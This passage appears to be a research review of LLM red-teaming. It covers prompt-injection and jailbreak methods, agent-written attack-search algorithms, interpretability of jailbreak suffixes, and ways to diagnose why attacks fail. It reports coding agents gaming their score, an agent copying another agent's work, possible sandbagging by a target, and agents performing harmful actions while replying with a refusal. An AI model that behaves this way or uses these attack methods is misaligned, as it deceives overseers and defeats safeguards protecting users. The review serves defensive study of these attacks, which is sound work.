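A harder question is whether GPT-5.6 learned to recognise where text comes from, which Ye and colleagues call role perception, or learned what these attacks look like, which they call memorisation. A model with role perception would ignore a command in a webpage however the attacker phrased it, while one that had memorised attacks would resist familiar ones but might fall for a new one. It might also treat legitimate requests that resemble attacks, or even its own reasoning, as suspicious.

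Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had succeeded, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks out of training and used them for testing. GPT-5.6's final resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the competition, except one that the judge had marked as a success by mistake.

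Memorising exact wordings cannot alone explain these results, because the model had not seen the attacks. But most of the attacks came from the same attacker, or from models closely related to it, and may share features that GPT-5.6 learned to spot. The human attacks were new in style, but people had written them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. At 89% resistance, about one attack in nine counts as a success, and at just over 50%, nearly half do. Wallace and colleagues attribute some of the model's remaining failures to grading mistakes, but do not say how many.

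GPT-5.6's reasoning is compatible with either account. In some published examples, the model writes that an instruction is untrusted because it came from a tool, which sounds like role perception. In others it describes the text as a malicious injection, which could be recognition of a familiar pattern. Ye and colleagues suggest running role probes on a model before and after such training to see whether planted text stops registering as reasoning. OpenAI could run this test on GPT-5.6 but has not published one.

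Edelman and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that would distinguish the two, on much smaller models. They first trained a tiny model on artificial conversations, and it learned to identify speakers by content. They then trained it to resist attacks with misleading content. It learned to resist them, but became vulnerable to fake structure, which it had previously resisted. Its attention had moved from the content to the nearest role label, whether real or fake.

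The result partly held for Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized language model that both kinds of attack fooled completely at first. After training on misleading content, it did very well on new attacks of that kind. Its accuracy rose only slightly on a few of the fake-structure attacks, to 36.2%, and did not improve on fakes of Qwen's own format. Training on fake structure gave no protection against misleading content.

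Something similar may have happened in production models. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its paper and its announcement differ on this). Edelman and colleagues later attacked GPT-5.4 with planted text that combined the style of a user's message with fake structure. The model carried out 47.8% of a set of malicious tasks when the planted text requested them and 49.8% when the real user did, so it gave the planted text almost the same authority as the user. The researchers let the planted text contain any characters, though some real tools would filter some of them out, and they did not test GPT-5.6.

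The role-confusion account predicts that attackers can imitate anything a model uses to infer who is speaking, which gives developers a reason to test fake structure after imitated reasoning. They would have no particular reason to do so if they knew only that GPT-5.6 resists 95.9% of imitated-reasoning attacks.

It also led to another defence. The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can compare the text's actual source with the source a probe finds represented inside the model. If the model represents part of a webpage as the user's words, the software can raise an alarm. Edelman and colleagues built such a detector by training a probe on conversations filled with random tokens. It separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly, and did better than detectors trained on real attacks. It works only for attacks that impersonate another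 role, so it would miss planted text that persuades the model while the model still represents it as part of a webpage.

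## Attacks with no readable reason, and explanations from inside the target

Readers can at least guess why GPT-Red's imitated reasoning works. Other attacks are strings of word fragments and symbols from several alphabets, with no ordinary meaning. A search program finds them by changing a few tokens at a time and keeping the changes that make the target more likely to give the desired reply. The program doesn't use a hypothesis about the target, so it produces no rationale to check.

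### How coding agents built new attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had coding agents write search programs of this kind rather than the attacks themselves. Each program searches for a suffix, a short string added to the end of a message. The programs need access to the target's internal calculations, which show how changing each token would affect the reply. A program's score is its loss, which falls as the desired reply becomes more probable.

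Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6, which started with 33 published methods and their results. In each round, it read the earlier results, wrote a new version, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power and checked the score. It also had to save the code and log the key idea and what to try next. The researchers therefore had both the code and the agent's own account of it, and they traced how each method developed from earlier ones.

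The best of the resulting algorithms succeeded on 80% of 40 new harmful requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, compared with 48% for the best published method. Others succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, where the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning.

Most of the progress came from recombining published methods and adjusting their settings. In one run of 124 versions, the sixth version combined two published methods, and the twenty-sixth merged that combination with an idea from the nineteenth. Another 46 versions changed only the settings, and one of these had the lowest loss of the run. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to continue when the search got stuck.

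The nineteenth version added up the losses of several parallel searches instead of averaging them. With six searches, this makes every step six times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying the step-size setting by six. The paper's appendix treats the two forms as the same rule. The merger was therefore closer to another change of settings than its description suggests.

To find out how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers repeated the experiment with only one published method in the library. Claude's lowest loss was 2.12 with one method and 0.12 with the full library. If these figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical probability of each desired token was about 12% with one method and 89% with the full library. GPT-5.5's lowest loss was 6.03 with one method and 1.06 with the full library. The comparison probably understates how much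 earlier work helped, because the agents still had internet access and Claude used it to find another published method.

The records also showed that some improvements were not real. In one run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of useful ideas after about 95 of 189 versions and began to game the score. It used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and started each search from the previous best suffix. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the changes did not help on new requests.

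GPT-5.5 was asked to make a model produce a random string, and it noticed that the search could start from a copy of that string. Testing on new strings did not expose this shortcut. The method's loss on them was 0.04, better than the 0.26 of Claude's best version. But it did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned published methods, because GPT-5.5 had not improved the search itself. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed from an earlier point, because the record of what its later methods were based on would have been misleading.

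### Why the log cannot explain the target

The log and the code show how an algorithm was developed, but not why the strings it finds work against the target. Two separate runs against the safeguard model produced very different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80% (though the paper's appendix gives 40% for the first). If such different searches can both succeed, the history of either one is little help in understanding the weakness they both exploit.

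The results on Meta-SecAlign make this clearer. The agents developed those algorithms by forcing three other, smaller models to output random strings. They had never tried a prompt injection or seen Meta-SecAlign, so their logs could not contain a reason for its failure.

The strings that worked on the safeguard model are mostly unreadable, although many contain a word that the model's chat format uses to open its reasoning. This could be a form of role confusion, but nobody tested this. Some of the strings that worked on Meta-SecAlign contain fragments of ordinary instructions, which fits earlier evidence that suffixes against adversarially trained models are more readable. But the researchers chose the published examples for their readability, and a readable fragment may not be the part that makes the string work.

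### Copying internal values between runs

If researchers can download a model's weights, they can look inside it for the reason an attack works. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the reply changes. In the pub quiz, one message might say that today is Friday and get the secret word, while an otherwise identical message says Tuesday and fails. A researcher could copy the chatbot's internal values for the day from the Friday run into the Tuesday run. If the chatbot then revealed the word, the copied information would be enough to cause the leak.

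In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied suffixes from GCG, the search algorithm that many of the methods in Claudini's library build on. They made 1,200 suffixes for the model Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes had some effect on instructions other than the one they were made for, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60% of them.

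The researchers first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. Attention is the only part of these models that carries information from one token to another. Between the user's message and the reply, the chat software inserts a few fixed tokens that mark where the reply begins. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the route to the fixed tokens consistently stopped the attack, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally.

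The suffix does more than make the model open its reply with a word such as "Sure" and then continue by itself. To test this, the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

They then used patching to test whether the information reaching the fixed tokens was sufficient. They took 300 pairs of prompts. Within each pair, the prompts had the same harmful instruction, but one had succeeded and the other had failed. They copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most pairs the model then complied, even though its prompt still contained the failed suffix.

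To measure how strongly a suffix controls these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated its share of what attention delivers to the last of them:

share = (suffix's contribution · total) / (total · total)

The contribution and the total are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's share is then 12/16, or 75%. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful instruction's share fell almost to zero in the later layers, a pattern the researchers call hijacking.

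The suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to hijack more strongly, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest. The link remained when the researchers looked only at attempts the model had refused, so it does not arise just because successful attacks look different inside the model from failed ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used this account to develop a repair. While the model ran, they identified the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the fixed tokens and weakened them by 90%. This doesn't require knowing where a suffix begins, so it works the same way on ordinary messages. They tested it on attacks that had originally worked about 60% of the time.

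| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Points lost on ordinary instructions | Points lost on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The attacks in this test came from searches against the unprotected models, so an attacker who knew about the repair might do better. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand a coding agent that adapts its attacks to it. The explanation identifies where the suffix acts and how strongly, but not what information in the suffix makes the model comply. The models were also small, and the researchers did not show that other kinds of jailbreak work the same way.

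### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

A mechanism that many suffixes share may not explain a particular jailbreak. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method for explaining individual jailbreaks. LOCA compares a run where the model refuses the plain harmful request with a run where it answers the jailbreak version. It then searches for a small set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the jailbreak.

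LOCA uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find concept-like features in the model's activity, similar to those that Wang and colleagues removed. Each change takes one feature at one token in the jailbreak run and gives it the value it had in the refused run. Trying every combination would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effects:

estimated effect = (change in the gap per unit of the feature) × (difference in the feature between the runs)

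The gap measures how far apart the two runs are in their probabilities for the first token of the reply. If the gap shrinks by 2 for each unit a feature increases, and the feature is 1.5 units higher in the refused run, copying its value from that run into the other should shrink the gap by 3. LOCA makes the change estimated to shrink the gap most, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats.

Kumar and Ahuja tested it on four models with jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 covering 35 methods. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak.

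| Model | Where LOCA made the changes | Average number of changes before refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 10 | 12 |

Kumar and Ahuja adapted two earlier methods to this task, but these usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both methods average their estimates over all the tokens and choose every change at once. LOCA performed worse when given the same limitations, partly because one change can alter the effect of the next.

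These counts treat a reply as a refusal if its first token matches that of the original refusal. This test is crude because some jailbroken replies begin like a refusal and then give the harmful answer. The first tokens already matched in 10% of eligible cases for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also had a judge read full replies to 50 of the Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes. LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the other two methods in every layer they tested.

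The plain request and the jailbreak usually differ in length, so LOCA has to match tokens in one to tokens in the other. Pairing them at random worked as well as pairing them in order, which makes the changes harder to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, copying that signal into the jailbreak run might restore refusal regardless of what the jailbreak had disturbed, and the changes could stop the attack without explaining why it had worked.

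In Kumar and Ahuja's detailed example, the jailbreak told Llama that it was in a special developer mode. Strengthening one feature in layer 11 and weakening another was enough to restore refusal. The first feature is usually active after harmful requests, and the second after requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed the model's detection of harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task. That conclusion depends heavily on how they interpret the two features.

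In layer 3, stopping the same jailbreak took five changes. The first weakened a feature with no clear meaning, and two others weakened one associated with text about chemical companies. The last, which restored refusal, strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. This is the opposite of what the explanation from layer 11 would suggest, and the researchers think they probably misread the feature. The changes worked in both layers, but only those in layer 11 gave a sensible explanation.

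### A plausible account that failed its test

An internal account can also sound sensible even though the intervention fails. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (July 2026), Wagle, Uddin and colleagues compared 30 attack prompts, four of which succeeded, with 30 harmless ones on Llama 2 7B. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active internal features and how these influenced each other.

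Success was correlated with changes in the paths between features (0.46), but not clearly related to how many features the attack weakened or how many new ones it activated. The paper's explanation is that successful jailbreaks route computation around the safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

The researchers then tested whether the newly active features caused the attacks to succeed. In each of the four successful attacks, they zeroed the three features whose activity had risen most. This did not restore the model's refusal in any of the four. The paper's abstract reports that targeted interventions improved robustness, but the paper describes no interventions other than these.

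Wagle and colleagues suggest that the attacks spread their effect over many features, so others compensate when a few are gone. That may be right, but the test was also weak. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, and the researchers chose them by size, not by their effect on the reply. LOCA chose changes by estimated effect and still needed at least six on average. Chance also matters with only four attacks, since a repair that works half the time would fail on all four in about 6% of such experiments.

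Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) appear to disagree, reporting in *SoK* that only 1% to 2% of neurons have a causal effect on safety. But that would still be 41 to 82 neurons in a layer of 4,096, so switching off three features could easily fail even if safety depends on a small part of the model. The two studies also divide up the model's activity differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

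The failure is evidence against the idea that these few prominent features caused the jailbreaks. It does not test the rerouted-path explanation, which still rests on a correlation with four successes, because the researchers never intervened on a path. The researchers also tried their measures on 500 more pairs, where the attack and the harmless prompt were about unrelated subjects. The path measure was zero for every pair because the two graphs had no paths in common.

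An explanation based on a model's internals therefore needs to be tested by intervention, just as an attacker's rationale does. Seeing a feature become active during an attack only suggests what to change, as the attacker's notes do. The intervention also has to match the explanation, so testing a claim about paths through the model requires blocking or restoring those paths.

### Changing the text one feature at a time

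Most testers cannot see or change a target's internal values, but they can change the text and watch what happens. Zhao and colleagues describe the simplest version. The tester replaces one token of a successful attack with a neutral symbol, sends it again and asks the judge for a new verdict:

effect of a token = |verdict on the original − verdict on the changed version|

If verdicts are scored as 1 or 0, a change has an effect of 1 if it flips the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The test works even if the attack has no readable meaning, though it identifies only which tokens matter, not why. A suffix of 30 tokens, the length Claudini's algorithms used against the safeguard model, needs 30 changed versions, one for each token. Testing every pair as well, in case two tokens can substitute for each other, takes another 435.

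With readable attacks, a tester can change larger features, such as the role an attack gives the model or the number of steps in the task. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, studied 37 such features. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and sent all 5,000 prompts to seven models. They labelled the features using simple rules and GPT-4o, then trained a model to infer which features cause which kinds of reply.

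The inferred causes of harmful answers included giving the model an admirable character, adding background information and asking for more steps. But the first two were also among the main direct causes of refusals, so knowing that a feature matters is not enough to predict the outcome. The outcome may also depend on what else is in the prompt.

As a check, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that features no longer matched the replies. The number of inferred links fell from 213 to 78, so most of the original links depended on real patterns in the data. But shuffling would also remove correlations that aren't causal. For example, if templates with many steps also tend to assign a role, the steps could appear to cause an effect that comes from the role.

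The researchers also rewrote failed prompts to strengthen the features they had identified, which comes closer to an experiment. Success rates rose on all four models tested, including from 23.7% to 28.0% on a Qwen model and from 14.3% to 15.1% on Llama 3. Because the rewritten prompts were slightly longer, the researchers also padded the originals with meaningless tokens to almost the same length. Padding raised the Qwen rate to at most 24.7% and slightly lowered the Llama rate, so length does not explain the gain on Qwen. The gain on Llama is small enough to be chance. If the 5,000 attempts set aside for testing were spread evenly over the seven models, the gain would be about five extra successes in 700.

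This doesn't change only one feature at a time, because a model did the rewriting and may also have altered the tone or wording. Pan and colleagues also studied only attacks built from templates, not optimised suffixes. Ye and colleagues' rewording test on forged reasoning was stricter and also needed no access to the model's internals.

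## Whether the attacker or the target better diagnoses a failed attack

A tester can ask a model why an attack failed instead of rewriting the attack piece by piece. In most of the systems described so far, the attacker worked this out from the target's replies and actions. The target's session contains more evidence, including its instructions, every tool result it received and often its reasoning, so the target may be able to explain the failure better than the attacker can.

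### Separating the diagnosis from the next attempt

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested this by splitting the attacker's work into two roles. A critic explains why the last attempt failed, and a proposer writes the next one. Either role can go to the session in which the target has just run or to a separate session. The sessions differ in what they contain, but the same model filled every role within each comparison, so a stronger model in one role cannot explain the results.

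The tasks came from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test platform built from simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Its judges check the final state of the simulated system, for instance to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. Kang and colleagues used tasks in telecoms, office workflow, customer management and coding. In the direct misuse tasks, the user gives the agent a malicious instruction. The others use prompt injection.

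| Who diagnosed the failure | Who wrote the next attack | All tasks | Direct misuse | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

A separate session wrote the attacks in both of the first two rows, so comparing them shows the effect of the diagnosis. The overall success rate was 5.9 points higher when the target's session diagnosed the failures, with a gain of 7.4 points for prompt injection and 2.9 for direct misuse.

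The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper gives no task counts or error bars. The largest gain in any domain was on direct workflow tasks, where success rose from 44.4% to 66.7%, then fell to 22.2% when the target also wrote the attacks. These rates equal 4/9, 6/9 and 2/9, so the gain could be only two tasks out of nine. The appendix also gives identical detailed results for telecoms and workflow, so at least one of those tables must be wrong.

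The averages are also hard to reconcile with the results for individual agents. Any weighting of the three main agents that gives the starting average of 73.1% for direct misuse would give a later average of about 78% or more, but the reported one is 76.0%. The arrangements may have used different sets of tasks.

The direction of the effect is better supported. Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of diagnosis on three agents, and on two more in a smaller follow-up with GPT-5.5. An agent here is a model plus the software framework that connects it to its tools.

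| Agent | Points gained on direct misuse | Points gained on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 7.3 | 11.3 |

The target's diagnosis did better in all ten comparisons. If it made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. However, in the customer-management tasks, prompt injections meant to delete sensitive files became less successful with this diagnosis on all three main agents.

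### Why the target's session helps

Suppose the pub's quiz chatbot also answers booking emails, and an attacker plants a request for the secret word in one of them. The chatbot confirms the booking without mentioning the quiz. It may have read the request and dismissed it, it may have followed a higher-priority instruction from the pub, or the email tool may have cut the message off before the request. An outside critic that sees only the confirmation cannot tell which happened, but the chatbot's session contains the email as the tool delivered it, which shows whether the request was cut off.

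Kang and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to explain why the target's diagnosis helped more with prompt injection. Those attacks depend on outside material, tools and the state of the system, and a summary for an outside critic can easily omit the detail that mattered. In direct misuse, the target sees the malicious instruction from the start, and an outsider can often work out what went wrong from an open refusal.

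The explanation is plausible, but the gain was larger for prompt injection on only three of the five agents, and on one of those the difference was less than a point. Much of the overall difference comes from Gemini.

An agent's reply can also mislead an outsider when a user misuses the agent directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built on the OpenAI and Google frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused in their reply. A critic who read only the reply would try to explain a refusal that had not prevented the action.

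To find out which part of the session helped, Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning and kept the rest of the interaction. The target then diagnosed its failures without that reasoning, and a separate session still wrote the attacks.

| Agent | Kind of attack | Success with the reasoning | Success without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Prompt injection | 31% | 17% | 14 |
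| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Direct misuse | 42% | 25% | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Prompt injection | 82% | 67% | 15 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct misuse | 71% | 65% | 6 |

The consistent loss suggests that the reasoning contained something useful for diagnosis. But in the main experiment, the same GPT-5.1 agent scored 66.1% on prompt injection and 85.5% on direct misuse under what appears to be the same arrangement. The paper does not explain why these rates differ from the 82% and 71% here. The differences are about as large as the effects in the table, so the exact losses may depend heavily on which tasks the researchers used.

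The experiment also leaves open whether the target has any advantage beyond the information it has. Kang and colleagues did not test an outside critic with access to the target's full record, including its reasoning. Such a critic might have done as well as the target.

In a study of ordinary task failures, an outside model diagnosed more failures correctly when it had a fuller record. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step that decided each failure. A diagnosing model found that step in 30% of runs with the complete record, but in only 17% when it had what the agents wrote without their inputs, instructions or system design. Removing the inputs alone lowered the figure to 19%, so most of the loss came from not knowing what each agent had read.

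### A useful diagnosis can be wrong

Kang and colleagues score a diagnosis by how often the attacks that follow it succeed. This measures how useful the diagnosis is to an attacker, which can differ from whether it is true. In their results, the target's diagnoses led to 63.2% success when a separate session used them and 46.2% when the target used them itself, even though who uses a diagnosis has no effect on whether it is true.

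Refusals explain part of the difference. Targets refused on 47.8% of tasks when they had to write the attacks, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote them. But GPT-5.1 on the OpenAI framework refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and its success on direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have been sandbagging, or performing below its ability, though they do not claim to know why.

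The target's diagnosis may also help partly because it includes advice. The researchers asked the target to identify where the attack failed, what stopped it, and what would have to change in a later attempt. A good suggestion could help the next attack even if the explanation before it was wrong. Sabbaghi and colleagues' attacker, for example, still succeeded on about half its requests when its feedback was based on a false ranking.

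The target also explains its decision after making it, and the hint experiments showed that models can leave out what influenced them. Asking what stopped the attack presupposes a particular cause, so the target may name one even if the attack failed by chance.

A tester could check the target's explanation for a failed attack by removing the stated cause. If the chatbot's stated reason for ignoring the planted request is the pub's rule against discussing the quiz by email, the tester can delete that rule in a test copy and rerun the attack unchanged. If the attack still fails as often, the rule was probably not needed to stop it.

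### An outside analyst for failed attacks

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on an outside diagnosis instead. Its system attacks agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, by planting prompt injections in forum comments. When an attack fails, an analyst model reads a roughly 650-token digest of the run, names the defence that blocked the attack and suggests a general way round it. The system stores the suggestion in a library that the attacker uses on all later tasks. The analyst has instructions to find patterns across a batch of failures, but according to the paper's appendix it receives one failed run at a time.

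The researchers tested the attacker with and without this analysis on 50 cases, allowing up to ten attempts per case. The analysis raised the success rate from 34% to 54% against Claude Opus 4.6, from 10% to 24% against Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. They then froze the library and tested it on 50 new cases with one attempt each. The success rate was 8 to 20 percentage points higher with the library, so the suggestions were useful beyond the failures that had prompted them.

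These results do not show that the analyst's diagnoses were right. The library also gave the attacker more approaches to choose from, and the researchers did not test approaches that the analyst invented without reading any failed runs. One suggestion based on failures against Claude Opus 4.6 raised success against Gemini 3.5 Flash from 8% to 18%. It may be a good attack on many models, whether or not the analyst understood why Opus 4.6 had resisted.

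The analyst's question can also produce false diagnoses, because the analyst must name the defence or behaviour that blocked each attack. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some failures involve no refusal or defence at all. They also count an attack as a failure if it does its harm but prevents the agent from finishing the user's task. In these uncommon cases, the analyst would be explaining resistance that had not occurred. The analyst also works from whatever narration or reasoning summary the target returns, which the digest shortens further.

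### Finding the decisive step in a log

A developer investigating a successful attack instead needs to know where the target failed. Researchers have measured how well models can identify where agents went wrong in failed attempts at ordinary tasks. These agents were not under attack, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a model would diagnose an attack.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical step as the first failure from which the agent does not recover. Its system derives rules from the agent's tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. It checks each step against these rules and gives the violations to a judge model, which picks the critical step. The table compares this system with the same judge without the violations or other added evidence.

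| Failed runs | Median length | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier studies | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The 82.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess in a three-step run would be right about a third of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive steps cluster near the start or end of runs, so always naming the first step, or always the last, is a strong baseline on every benchmark it examined.

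Other recent results are similar. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best of six judge models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs. On the older Who&When benchmark, the best single model in *FALAT* (2026) found the decisive step in 38.8% of runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 18.9% of runs by hand-designed teams. FALAT's own method found it in 46.0% and 29.1%, respectively.

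Models often identify a symptom of a failure instead of its cause. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it. AgentRx gave the cause as a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5.1 often named a later step in the same chain of events. An analyst of a compromised agent could make the same mistake by blaming the step that sent out the data, when the agent had accepted the attacker's false premise much earlier.

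Changing a step and rerunning the rest gives better evidence than reading the trace alone. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step of a failed run with up to three corrected versions, and counts that step as a cause of the failure if at least one replacement makes the run succeed. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

This measures whether the agent could have been rescued at that step, not whether it went wrong there. A good correction late in the run can make up for an earlier mistake. Chance can also make a step look responsible. If reruns from a step succeed 20% of the time whatever the replacement, at least one of three will succeed about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Where the researchers could not rerun the steps, a model predicted the outcome. The model proposing corrections also had access to the right answer, and withholding it lowered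 the score by 21 points on one web-research benchmark.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, deal with chance by restarting the agent many times from different points in the same run. The value V(t) is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from step t. The loss at that step is

loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In one coding task, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 but in none of 32 from just after it. In step 6, it ran a harmless-looking file search that led it to focus on the wrong part of the program.

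The researchers measured 47 failed runs in this way, with an average of 331 restarts each, and asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake. In only 7 of 188 answers did the models pick the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At 66% of the steps they marked, it did not fall at all. One human reader did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 steps marked by the reader that the researchers tested also showed no drop.

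The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because the first mistake need not be the step with the largest loss. The measurement is also imprecise. In simulated repeats, the procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss, so those runs may not have had one decisive step. The same could be true of an attack that persuades the target gradually.

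Researchers can also create failures whose cause they already know. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro was built by planting errors in successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. A tester could disable one safeguard in a target and see whether the attacker, the target or an outside analyst identifies which one. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though.

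### What a defender should keep

A defender should store the target's record with the attacker's, because the attacker can only guess what happened inside the target. The target's record should include its instructions, the exact text and tool results it received, its actions and any available reasoning. The target's developer can keep the most complete record because it has access to the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI gave to its Atlas attacker. Other testers can record everything that passes through their own software and ask the target to explain what it did before they close the session.

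Diagnosing a failed attack also requires these records. If the pub's chatbot says it recognised the planted request as suspicious, the pub may trust it with more email. But the stored tool result might show that the request never reached the chatbot, in which case the attack did not test its judgement.

Kang and colleagues' results support asking the target about failures, but the researchers did not ask targets to explain attacks that had worked. A target that has just mistaken planted text for its user's wishes may give that mistaken belief as its reason. The defender could look for the point where the attack began to work by restarting the target from earlier steps, as Shen and colleagues did. This requires saved copies of the system's state as well as a transcript. Shen and colleagues replayed the recorded commands and could exactly reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the output of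 the others changed each time.

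## Explanations stated before the attack and then tested

The diagnoses described so far came after an attack, when the model explaining it already had the result. AHA, a system by Mao and colleagues, must instead write down why an attack will work, and what would disprove that reason, before it writes the attack.

AHA attacks two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Mao and colleagues ran each agent on three models, MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and took their test cases from three collections. The first is DTap, the platform of simulated services that Kang and colleagues used. The second, *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), has 2,653 cases in which a user leads an agent into harm through steps that each look acceptable. The third, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), has 560 cases of prompt injections planted in shopping, software and everyday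 tasks. The two agents, three models and three collections make 18 settings, and AHA searches each one separately.

### Committing to a reason

A coordinating model picks a case and hands the work to separate agents. The first, the hypothesiser, writes down what in the target will let the attack through, what the target will visibly do as a result, and what result would show the hypothesis is wrong. A second agent designs an attack to test the hypothesis. It must keep to the hypothesis even if the hypothesis seems weak, so that a bad one can fail clearly. After the target has run, a third agent, the reflector, reads the record and labels the hypothesis.

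The label is "confirmed" only if the target did what the hypothesis predicted, and for the stated reason. It is "falsified" if the falsifier occurred, and "inconclusive" if neither happened, for instance because the run crashed or the target stopped to ask a question. After every ten rounds, a critic checks the results for vague hypotheses, neglected kinds of harm, and attacks that succeed only by exploiting the judge.

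The hypothesiser's input depends on the aim of the round. When it has to find a new weakness, it receives only the number of explanations AHA has and the kinds of harm they cover, because reading the explanations might lead it back to the same ideas. In other rounds, it receives one earlier explanation in full and extends it, tries it on another kind of harm, or retests it. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, plays every role in a given search, so the reflector may share the hypothesiser's mistakes.

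### What stating the reason first rules out

AHA found the ownership example, described earlier, in Claude Code running on MiniMax. The explanation is that the agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of an authorisation check, and seeing the agent verify ownership would falsify it. AHA confirmed this explanation eight times and never falsified it.

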